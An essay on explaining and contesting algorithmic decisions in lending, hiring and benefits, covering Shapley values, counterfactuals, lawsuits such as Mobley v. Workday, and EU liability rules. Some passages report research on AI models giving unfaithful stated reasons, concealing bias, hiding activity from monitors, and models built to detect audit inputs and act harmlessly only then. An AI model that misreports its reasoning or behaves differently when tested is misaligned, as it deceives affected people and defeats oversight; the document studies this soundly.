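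Shapley values divide a score among the facts that produced it. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of joint work. Suppose the average applicant earns €2,900, owes €6,000 and scores 0.86, while the refused applicant scores 0.76. If the software starts with the average applicant and substitutes the refused applicant's income, the score falls to 0.80. Substituting her debts as well brings it to 0.76. In the opposite order, her debts lower the score to 0.84 and her income then lowers it to 0.76. Income therefore lowers the score by 0.06 in the first order and 0.08 in the second, while debts lower it by 0.04 and 0.02. The Shapley values are the averages, −0.07 for income and −0.03 for debts, and they add up to the full difference of −0.10.

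Ten facts can enter the calculation in 3,628,800 different orders, so the software usually uses a sample of them. The result also depends on the starting point, so a lender that compared the applicant with people it had barely approved would get different values. Similarly, American lenders can arrive at different "principal reasons" under Regulation B.

### The refused loan, with a wrong file and a right one

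The applicant earns €2,600 a month, so when the lender tells her, "With a monthly income of €2,500, we would have approved you," her file probably contains an error. The model could instead be approving people who earn €2,500 and refusing otherwise identical people who earn €2,600, a strange pattern that badly built models do produce. A copy of her file would show whether her income was recorded incorrectly. Once the lender enters €2,600, her score rises to 0.81 and she gets the loan.

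LIME and Shapley values would have been less useful to her. Both would show that her income lowered her score, which she might well accept, since €2,600 is below average too. They would expose the mistake only if the lender also showed her the figure it had used.

If the file is right and she does earn €2,100, the software still produces the same sentence, because it has the same file and the same model. She learns that another €400 a month would have got her the loan, but not whether the refusal was a mistake. Her true chance of repaying might be 0.70, in which case the lender was right by its own standard, or 0.85, in which case the model underestimated it. All three methods examine only the model's estimate, *p̂*, and not the true probability, *p*, which determines whether the refusal was correct.

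The sentence may be unreliable even as advice. Huang and Grote note that counterfactual explanations often ignore how one fact affects another. If she took a second job to earn the €400, her savings might change too, and the model might not score her as the explanation implied.

### Errors somewhere nearby

Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that explanations help people find errors when a model's behaviour conflicts with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues examine how much such a conflict can prove. They call a decision *normatively contestable* if it is normatively incorrect and *epistemically contestable* if it is epistemically incorrect. They also define two weaker conditions that concern people similar to the applicant, not necessarily the applicant herself.

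| Condition | What has gone wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The lender refused someone who would repay | Usually nothing at the time, but new evidence about her comes closest |
| Epistemically contestable | The lender refused someone whose true probability of repaying meets its threshold | Wrong data in her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The model gives the wrong decision to her or to someone similar | A counterfactual that conflicts with a correct intuition |
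| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for her or for someone similar | A LIME weight that points in the wrong direction |

To illustrate the problem, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a well-known set of German credit records and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved for 1,382. This conflicts with the common intuitions that nearly identical people should get the same decision and that asking for more money should not improve someone's chances. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight.

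The applicant can conclude only that the model made an error somewhere, although her case seems strong. The error might be that it refused her, or that it would approve the larger loan. In one of their counterexamples, slightly adapted, a lender requires a probability of 0.50. One applicant's true probability is 0.20 and a similar applicant's is 0.26, so the lender should refuse both. Its faulty model doubles low probabilities, giving 0.40 and 0.52, so the lender approves only the second. A counterfactual explanation would show the first applicant that the lender approves someone almost identical to her. She would have found a real error, but the error is the second applicant's approval, so it doesn't entitle her to a loan.

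A LIME explanation can prove even less. In another counterexample, a model's estimates fall as the true probability rises, and LIME describes this perfectly. Yet the model approves everyone in the neighbourhood, and they all deserve approval. The same limit applies to *anchors*, another common method. An anchor is a set of facts that is enough to determine the model's decision in similar cases, such as a long repayment period and a low bank balance.

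These results depend on the person's intuition being correct, and it may not be. A lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income may come with unstable self-employment.

The German example doesn't show how often explanations reveal such oddities. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let the model grow as complex as it could, and they picked the most striking counterfactual from all the refused applicants. The model was right about only 68% of the people in the test. Since 70% of the people in the records were good risks, approving everyone would have done better. But their theorems don't depend on the example. A better model would make nearby errors rarer, but it wouldn't show whose decision was wrong.

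### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards.

The simplest case is wrong data. If the applicant proves that she earns €2,600, and the model approves her at that income, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. This assumes that the model is right, which a lender can hardly deny while relying on it to refuse people. She also needs a way to find out what the model does with the correct figure. A later section discusses whether people should have a right to query the model.

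Another kind of evidence is *predictive multiplicity*, the existence of several models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about the same person. Some of the choices made in training a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers with which the process starts. Suppose the lender repeats the training 100 times with different choices, and 60 of the resulting models refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. Then 60 models are wrong if she should be approved and 40 are wrong if she should be refused, so a model chosen at random from the 100 has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong. In general, the chance of error is at least as large as the smaller group's share of the models.

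This bound describes the whole procedure before anyone knows which model the lender will pick, so it does not mean that there is a 40% chance that her refusal was wrong. Once a model has refused her, whether the refusal was wrong depends on what the correct decision is, and the split among the models doesn't settle that. A lender could even point out that most of its models would refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues think that multiplicity can be enough to justify reversing a decision. It seems a better argument for having a person look at the case, because it shows that she may have been refused because of an arbitrary choice between models. Even if all 100 models gave the same decision, that would not show it was right, because they learned from the same data.

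*Overruling evidence* consists of facts that the model didn't use. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes, and the refused applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. The refusal could then be correct given the facts the model used but wrong given everything the lender now knows. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the *principle of total evidence*, according to which people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed this principle in 1947. They also offer a proof that giving an ideal model more facts does not increase its mistakes on average.

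That proof gives every mistake equal weight, which suits a threshold of 0.50. A lender that requires 0.80 in effect treats a bad loan as four times as costly as a lost customer, and having more facts may lead it to reject more people who would have repaid. The result still holds for such a lender if each mistake is weighted by its cost. A bigger problem in practice is that the lender has no model for estimating how much a job contract should raise the score. The applicant therefore has to persuade someone, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on negotiation.

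They say the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. Their case is strongest for the data, which people can already obtain and correct, and for new facts, since Article 22 lets people express their point of view. It is weaker for multiplicity, because a court would have to accept that an "explanation" includes the uncertainty of a decision, and lenders would have to train models they don't otherwise need.

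### Enough for a review

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about wrong data, but they ask for less from the person who contests a decision. For contestability, they require only evidence strong enough to trigger a review of the decision, not to overturn it. The German applicant's counterfactual doesn't prove that the model should have approved her. But if a bank learned that it would have approved her had she asked for 38 marks more, it ought to look at the case again.

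This is partly a disagreement about words, since Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for a challenge. But most models make errors somewhere, so if any nearby error were enough, almost everyone could demand a review. Huang and Grote therefore require a "serious possibility of error", and leave each legal system or institution to define it.

They also differ about the relationship between the decision-maker and the person affected. The theorems of Freiesleben and colleagues concern a lender that wants to lend to people who will repay, so it should welcome proof that it has misjudged someone. Huang and Grote describe the relationship as adversarial, because an institution that admits an error may lose public trust or face a lawsuit. Each description fits some cases. A bank loses money by refusing a good customer, but an agency that wrongly accuses someone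 of fraud may lose more by admitting the mistake than by letting it stand. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that many real disputes are adversarial and leave them for future work.

The most substantial difference concerns discrimination. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a job applicant named Kenji learns that he would have got the job if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. They argue that he can demand a reversal on the second ground, even if the first involves a smaller change. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical grounds aside, so their theorems don't count against this argument. Kenji's complaint is about what the model did, which a counterfactual can show, so he doesn't need to know how well he would have performed in the job.

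The counterfactuals that help people contest decisions are therefore often useless as advice, and vice versa. Kenji can gain experience but can't change his race, so an explanation designed for recourse will normally leave race out.

However, many models don't take race as an input, so changing it can't change the output. A counterfactual would therefore suggest that such a model didn't discriminate, even if it used postcodes that closely track race. Huang and Grote acknowledge this problem of proxies. Detecting such discrimination usually requires results for many people, which a performance audit can provide but an explanation of one decision can't.

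### Choosing a convenient explanation

The explanations discussed so far have described the model accurately. Computer scientists call this *faithfulness* and have many ways to define and measure it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that these measures can disagree and that earlier researchers have not said what would justify choosing one for a particular use.

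Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most of the data scientists interviewed for a 2022 study by the computer scientist Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues had seen this happen. Even the term "Shapley values" covers several methods. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared eight definitions of them in a study of 3,735 interactions between people and AI. The explanations consistently made analysts more confident without improving their performance, and common measures of an explanation's quality poorly predicted whether it helped anyone decide.

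A lender could exploit these disagreements without saying anything false. If it knew that its income records were unreliable, it could cite applicants' debts as the reason for refusal whenever possible. An applicant would have no way to notice, since the statement about her debts would be true. Huang and Grote call picking the explanations that suit the decision-maker "explanation hacking", a term from the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

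A dishonest deployer could go further and build a model that hides its discrimination from explanation programs. In 2020 the computer scientist Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex but looked harmless when tested with LIME and SHAP, a popular program for computing Shapley values. Both programs test a model on artificial cases, which often don't resemble real people. Part of each model learned to recognise these cases, so the model could apply a harmless rule to them and the discriminatory rule to real people. LIME then usually attributed the decisions to an irrelevant factor. SHAP was harder to fool, but the method sometimes worked on it too. The following year, Slack and colleagues showed that developers could also manipulate counterfactual explanations, by training models so that a tiny change to someone's file made the search produce much easier advice.

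These experiments show that deception is possible, but not that any lender has practised it. In 2022, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued that, even without deliberate fraud, explanations generated after the fact are unsuitable for achieving the law's transparency aims when the deployer and the person affected by the decision have opposing interests. The deployer chooses the model, the explanation method and the method's settings, and there is usually no single correct explanation to check the result against.

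An independent body could reduce the problem by choosing the method and running it on the lender's actual model. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) make a related proposal for credit scoring, which would treat explanations as a public good and involve an intermediary. The lender could then no longer pick the most convenient explanation, but the intermediary would still have to choose between methods that disagree.

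### What legal experts made of the explanations

European law also raises the question of whether such explanations give people what they are entitled to. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) put this question to legal experts on the GDPR in *The explanation dialogues*. They approached about thirty, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and also held six interviews. The experts had to imagine advising a bank that had refused a customer a loan. The bank's model was right about 81.5% of the time.

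Each expert saw a chart of Shapley values for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a chart of Shapley values, a pair of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules. Most found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete, and unsuitable for checking whether the decision was lawful. The chart for the whole model did worst. One expert complained that it was impossible to build a coherent argument from that chart alone.

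The experts rated counterfactuals somewhat higher. In a small majority of answers, they considered counterfactuals suitable for contesting a decision, though not for checking whether it was lawful and fair. One expert said the customer could use them "to verify that their data are entered correctly", and another could not see how they would help anyone detect discrimination. In the hypothetical loan, likewise, a counterfactual can reveal an incorrect income figure but not whether the refusal was otherwise right.

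State and colleagues also described two kinds of refusal to each expert, one based on a correct prediction and one on an incorrect prediction, but the difference had no noticeable effect on the answers. One would expect this if the explanations contain little that separates good decisions from bad ones, although several experts thought that customers need the same information in both cases. Nine experts took part, and only six assessed the counterfactuals, so the study can reveal problems but can't show how common these opinions are among lawyers. The researchers also told the experts nothing about manipulation, since they assumed that the bank's explanations were honest.

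Analyses of the law have found similar gaps. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from several fields of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They concluded that each field needs explanations with different properties and that no current method fully satisfies any field's requirements. The methods fell short mainly in correctness and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) turns the AI Act's provisions into requirements for faithfulness, robustness and limited complexity, and ranks methods by how well they might meet them. Even the highest-ranked method might still fall short of what a court would accept.

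Górski thinks better methods would not solve the problem. He cites research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of technical explanations that highlighted the passages with the most influence on a text classifier. Lawyers expect facts, evidence and arguments. He compares a bank that uses a credit score to a court that hears an expert witness. Even if judges nearly always follow the expert, they can't justify a judgment just by saying that the expert reached that conclusion. In his view, a bank shouldn't simply cite the score either.

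The comparison works well when the bank has reasons for its decision besides the score. It is less helpful if the score is the only reason, because a well-argued letter might then justify the refusal on grounds that played no part in it. The letter could still be useful, since the customer could dispute its facts. The legal scholar Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, is more hopeful about technical methods and suggests that counterfactuals might help meet the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

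### The stated reasons of language models

Language models seem to offer the kind of explanation that Górski's lawyers would recognise, but nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached its answer. If an employer asks a model to assess a job application and give its reasons, it will write a clear paragraph about the candidate's experience and skills. But it produces that paragraph in the same way as any other text. The same is true of the chain of reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

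Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons leave out something that affected its answer. They change one fact, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention that fact. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

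A hiring study from that year is closer to the decisions at issue here. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave several language models realistic job descriptions and CVs that differed only in details suggesting the candidate's race or sex. The models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%, but their written reasoning showed no sign of this and cited neutral factors such as qualifications. A rejected candidate who read those reasons would have had no grounds to suspect discrimination. Karvonen and Marks detected it by running the same CV many times with different names.

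Unfaithful reasons are less common in some other tests. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, is probably rationalising. By this measure, the rate in 2025 ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. But the test catches only contradictions, so a model with a consistent hidden bias would pass it.

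Written reasoning may be more reliable when a task is too hard for a model to do without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models were much less able to hide what they were doing from a monitor on such tasks. This is of limited help to job applicants, because a model can reject a CV without writing anything first. All of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

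*The Case Against Explainability* raised the concern in 2023 that language models could make it easier to manipulate people with explanations. The danger is greatest when a person has only the explanation. If a job applicant can also have the employer rerun her application with one fact changed, she can test the stated reason, although one rerun may not be enough because language models' answers can vary between runs.

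### Simpler models and modest claims

Defenders of explanation can answer many of these criticisms by recommending simpler models, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long done. If a lender scores applicants by adding up points for each fact about them, the points table is the model. There is no separate formula that might describe it wrongly, and the lender can't choose between LIME and Shapley values to find the more flattering account. If the lender gives the applicant the completed table, she will see that it wrongly lists her income as €2,100.

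Górski cautions that even interpretable models usually require some expertise, and that banks value their simplicity mainly for internal work. A simple model can also be wrong about someone. If the applicant really earns €2,100, she can see from the points table exactly how the lender reached 0.76, but not whether her true chance of repaying is higher. Equally accurate points tables could give her different scores, just as complex models could.

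Another reply is that critics ask too much of explanations. People who start a lawsuit don't have to prove their case on the first day, and an explanation can be useful by showing someone where to look. An expert in the study by State and colleagues made this point about Shapley values, saying that customers would at least "know where to further inquire". On this view, the counterfactual only has to help the applicant notice that €2,500 is less than she earns, which she can then prove with her payslip.

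This reply is convincing when the lender has to respond to her question and can do so quickly, for example by taking a few minutes to compare a payslip with her file. It is less convincing when her file is accurate and she must next show that the model misjudged her. She would then need either the results of other models, or new evidence and an official with the authority to consider it, and further explanation of the original score would not provide these.

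## Redress without an explanation

A person may get redress even if she can't learn why a system rejected her. She may be able to show that the system rejects people like her too often. Sometimes the law makes the company prove that its system worked properly, and sometimes she can have a human decide her case again.

### Two birth dates

In 2020 a woman applied to tutor online for iTutorGroup. She gave her real date of birth, and the company rejected her immediately. About a day later she applied again with a more recent date of birth but otherwise identical information, and iTutorGroup offered her an interview. HR Dive takes this account from a complaint by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

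The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. It said the company had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but settled in 2023, so no court ruled on the evidence. The EEOC announced that the rejected applicants would share $365,000.

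*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), a survey of legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, attributes the EEOC's success to patterns in the outcomes of many applicants. By the agency's account, however, one applicant exposed the problem by applying twice as an experiment. The agency presumably needed the company's records to count the other affected applicants, but her two applications already showed what had made the difference in her case.

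The experiment worked well because the alleged rule was simple. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the EEOC's complaint never mentioned AI, only software that asked for a date of birth and applied a cut-off. A machine-learning model might not use birth dates but still give applicants lower scores for an early graduation year. Changing the date of birth would then not reveal the bias, and an applicant would have to guess what else to change.

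### Workday and the missing data

American law also forbids some hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group even if nobody intended them to. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*. In an age case, the applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice they object to and show that it caused the disparity.

Suppose a screening tool recommends 300 out of 1,000 applicants under 40, and 200 out of 1,000 older ones. If age made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times. The older applicants might still have been less qualified, and the employer can defend the tool by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The case may therefore still involve an explanation, but the employer has to provide it and may lose if it can't.

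Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring platform and was rejected each time. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Workday says that its tools assess qualifications and that employers make the decisions.

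In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a group, or "collective", of applicants aged 40 and over. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that the question of whether Workday's system disadvantaged older people had the same answer for all of them, even though their qualifications differed and employers gave the system's recommendations different weight. Preliminary certification only allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants and invite them to join, which more than 15,000 people did.

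The plaintiffs then needed data, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused them two of the most useful kinds (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). One was the records of people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records. Workday's contracts let it hand them over under a court order, but the judge held that this did not give it legal control of them, because it couldn't demand them from its customers at will.

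The other was Workday's own bias tests. Judge Beeler held that attorney-client privilege covered them, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the tests were meant to help them give legal advice. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, the plaintiffs were after "the guts of its AI program". But a bias test measures a program's results, which people can read without understanding its internals. The ruling gives companies a reason to have lawyers run their tests, as Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend. Judge Beeler also held that merely mentioning the tests in a fact sheet did not waive the privilege, so a company that follows this advice could tell customers that it tests for bias and keep the results from anyone who sues.

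The plaintiffs did obtain reports on Workday's own workforce, because the company uses the same tools in its own hiring. In June 2026 Judge Lin also let them proceed under California's employment discrimination law, as Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026). She allowed a claim that the tools screen out ill people by detecting signs such as medical leave, but struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it had used the tools on its own applicants.

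In September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's reply of 10 November, which relies heavily on gaps in the evidence. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also wants to break up the age collective because, for most of its members, nothing shows that the tools ever scored them. Applicants can't easily prove they were scored, since each employer decides whether to switch the tools on and doesn't have to tell them.

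There may be ways round the missing ages. In an earlier age discrimination case against Google, a court told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates instead. Comparing employers that used the tools with employers that didn't could also test causation without examining the software. Workday says the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged tool and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair point against the plaintiffs, but it is a weak test because it relies on the recollections of people who joined a lawsuit. Hiring records from both groups would be much better evidence. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

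Applicants may increasingly have to bring such cases themselves. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC's enforcement priorities have shifted, but private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact.

Even a successful statistical case doesn't show which of the rejected applicants would otherwise have been hired. American courts have partly solved this problem in cases of systematic intentional discrimination. Since *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), once workers prove such a pattern, the employer must show a lawful reason for rejecting each individual. But no such presumption helps the loan applicant whose file lists the wrong income. Her lender's mistakes may be spread evenly across groups, in which case comparing them would show no difference.

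### How often people win without evidence

Stewart's survey covers 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 about jobs, credit, housing, healthcare, benefits, policing and online platforms. Stewart recorded whether the people challenging a system had obtained evidence about it and whether they had won. A win could be a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of the 120 resolved cases, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they had obtained evidence and 1 of the 11 in which they had not. In that one case, a public outcry led California's unemployment agency to restore accounts it had locked.

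He also recorded how well the organisation had explained its decision.

| Explanation given | Won, with evidence access | Won, without evidence access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

On these figures, access to evidence made an enormous difference and the quality of the explanation made almost none. However, only four people had a detailed explanation and no evidence.

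Stewart says the figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never sue. People who get access but find nothing incriminating may drop their claims. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong.

The coding is a further problem. Stewart did all of it himself, and although he reached the same result on evidence access in 47 of the 50 cases he recoded two weeks later, another person might have disagreed with him both times. In borderline cases, he counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and as having no access if they could say only that the system was biased. People with specific claims are likely to do better in court anyway, so his measure of access partly reflects the strength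 of the case.

His totals are also inconsistent. The main results include 11 resolved cases without access, the table above has 13, and the list of cases in the appendix has 14. The main text describes three of those 14 as cases that had access and failed. Another three, brought by Uber and Lyft drivers, ended because the drivers had signed arbitration clauses, which would have kept them out of court regardless of their evidence.

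Some of the labels are hard to defend. Stewart classifies the Dutch SyRI case as one of full access, but the court in The Hague said the government had given it nothing it could verify. He also says plaintiffs in six lawsuits against online platforms had full access to evidence and lost only because of Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. But courts dismissed those suits before the plaintiffs could obtain the companies' internal documents.

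The survey still supports the modest conclusion that people who can't get evidence about a system seldom win in court. The SyRI ruling suggests they can win when the government has to justify intruding into their private lives. The Dutch government lost because it withheld information that might have justified the intrusion. In a Houston case outside the survey, teachers could not check their scores, and the judge refused to dismiss their due process claim for that reason. The two sides then settled.

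### Making the company prove its case

EU discrimination law has worked this way for decades. In 1989 the Court of Justice ruled on pay at the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, where men earned on average 6.85% more than women in the same grades. The company paid supplements for qualities such as flexibility, and employees couldn't tell how it had calculated them. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate, even if the women can't show how their pay was calculated.

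This rule helps only people who have the averages. In 2012 the Court ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a software developer. A German company had rejected her twice without saying whom it had hired. The Court held that she had no right to that information, but that a court deciding whether to presume discrimination could take into account the company's refusal to disclose anything.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies the same idea more systematically. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. She must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

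Suppose a program sets a patient's insulin dose too high and she ends up in hospital. If she can make her claim plausible with evidence such as a record of the doses and her blood sugar, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the program was defective. It must also presume this if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such defects.

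Even after the manufacturer has disclosed everything, the model's complexity may make it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or its causal link to her injury. She then need only show that the defect or the link is likely, and the court must presume it. The directive's recitals add that she can show this difficulty without explaining the AI system's characteristics. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive therefore lets a person win even when no one can say how the model produced its output, a problem that the courts in the government cases never reached.

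But the directive covers few of the decisions discussed so far. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. A refused loan or a rejected job application is therefore outside the directive, unless perhaps it led to a medically recognised psychological injury. The defendant is usually the manufacturer or importer, not the bank or employer that used the system.

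In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have covered more of these cases. It would have applied to fault-based claims for damages under national law, including claims by job applicants who had suffered discrimination. Courts could have ordered the builders and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's output.

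The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The withdrawal matters less to people with a discrimination claim, who can still use the older rules on the burden of proof. People who lost money because of carelessness in how a system was built or used, rather than discrimination, get no such help from EU law, though national courts may have their own rules on disclosure. Both directives concern compensation, and neither would have obliged a lender to reconsider a loan.

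### A right to query the model

Stewart proposes letting people openly test altered applications, as the iTutorGroup applicant did covertly with a false date of birth. After an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see the score, its margin of uncertainty and her ranking for each. The company would not have to reveal the model's code or training data. The test would have to use the version that made the decision, and if the company hadn't kept it, the law would presume in her favour.

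She would be entitled to appeal if an alteration changed her result enough, for example by turning a rejection into an acceptance or by moving her more than 15 percentile points in the ranking, or more than 5 if she is near the threshold. The company would then have to justify the difference to an adjudicator. Regulators would draw up standard sets of alterations that shouldn't matter, such as different names or date formats, and the system would run these automatically for people who didn't know what to test.

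Stewart illustrates the idea with an invented engineer, Maria, aged 58, who scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. Replacing "J2EE, SOAP" in her list of skills with "Spring Boot, REST" raises it to 0.69. The first result looks like age discrimination, although a file that combines 25 years' experience with a 2011 degree may be unlike any in the model's training data. The second may be legitimate, because the technologies differ and the job may require the newer ones. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes should be irrelevant, and he leaves that to the adjudicator.

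The thresholds could also allow too many appeals. Stewart estimates that about 8% of alterations would move someone by 20 percentile points and about 40% would move them by 10. Even at the 8% rate, a person who ran 15 independent tests would have a 71% chance of finding at least one 20-point change, and the proposed threshold is only 15 points. If most rejected applicants can appeal, being eligible no longer indicates that a decision is likely to be wrong.

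Companies might worry that people will use the queries to game the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries are far too few to map a complex model, and that testers have checked American landlords for discrimination since 1968 without this problem. For fraud detection, where cheats would gain most, he would give access only to licensed representatives. He also worries that companies could program a system to behave well when it detects a test, so he suggests unannounced inspections and penalties like those for emissions fraud.

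The refused loan applicant would need only one query. She enters her real income, and the new score shows that the lender would have approved her. Queries would be less help to an applicant whose file is accurate, since they reveal only how the model behaves, not whether its assessment of her is wrong.

Many of the answers would count as explanations under the definition of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, which includes saying whether a change in some factor would have changed the decision. When Maria alters her graduation year, she submits false information to learn what affected her score, and the answer is a counterfactual explanation. The loan applicant's query is different because she submits true information, much like having a second laboratory retest a sample. She learns what the decision should have been by the lender's own method, and she doesn't need to know why the first score was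 0.76.

Stewart's contrast between explanation and evidence is partly a matter of wording, because his definition of full access can include a system's logic, which most people would call an explanation. But his proposal would let the person affected by a decision choose what to ask about it. A lender with unreliable income records could no longer direct every applicant's attention to their debts, because an applicant could test her income herself. Someone else could then reproduce her result.

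### A fresh decision by a person

The same applicant could get her loan without querying anything if a bank employee looked at her payslip. An employee who decides the case again doesn't have to work out how the model reached its result. He can correct the file and rerun the model, or set the score aside and judge the application himself. Human review is also the most promising remedy for someone with new evidence that the model can't use, such as a signed contract for a better job.

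European data protection authorities said in their guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR that the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new the person provides. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, goes further for people such as Uber drivers. It requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The directive also gives workers a right to an explanation, but the review doesn't depend on their understanding it.

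American health insurance offers some evidence of how much appeals can achieve. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private insurers running Medicare Advantage plans for older and disabled people fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of these refusals, but insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, and many of the original decisions may not have involved an algorithm. Still, many people got a refusal overturned without learning how the insurer had reached it, and many more might have if they had appealed.

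Reviewers do not always use their authority. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded from research on such oversight that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They often defer to the software, or override it in ways that make decisions worse. A reviewer who sees only the score and the same faulty file will probably confirm the refusal. The loan applicant needs a reviewer who asks her whether the file is right and whose job routinely includes reversing decisions.

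Reconsideration is also hard to offer at the scale of online hiring. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting platform in 2024, and that employers made about 27 million offers. By Stewart's figures, about 4% of American consumers with active credit dispute their credit reports each year. If the same share of unsuccessful applications led to a request for review, employers would have about 13 million cases to reconsider. Many reviews would come too late, because an employer can't easily give a wrongly rejected applicant a job it has since filled. The applicant would have to seek compensation instead, and would again need evidence.

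## The case for testing performance instead

Reviewing decisions one at a time is slow, and it helps only the people who ask for a review. An institution that made fewer mistakes would have less to review. Some philosophers therefore think that institutions should test AI systems thoroughly instead of explaining them, and that good enough results justify using a system nobody understands.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

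The philosopher Alex John London gave an influential version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies moods. Doctors were right to prescribe both, because patients who took them did better.

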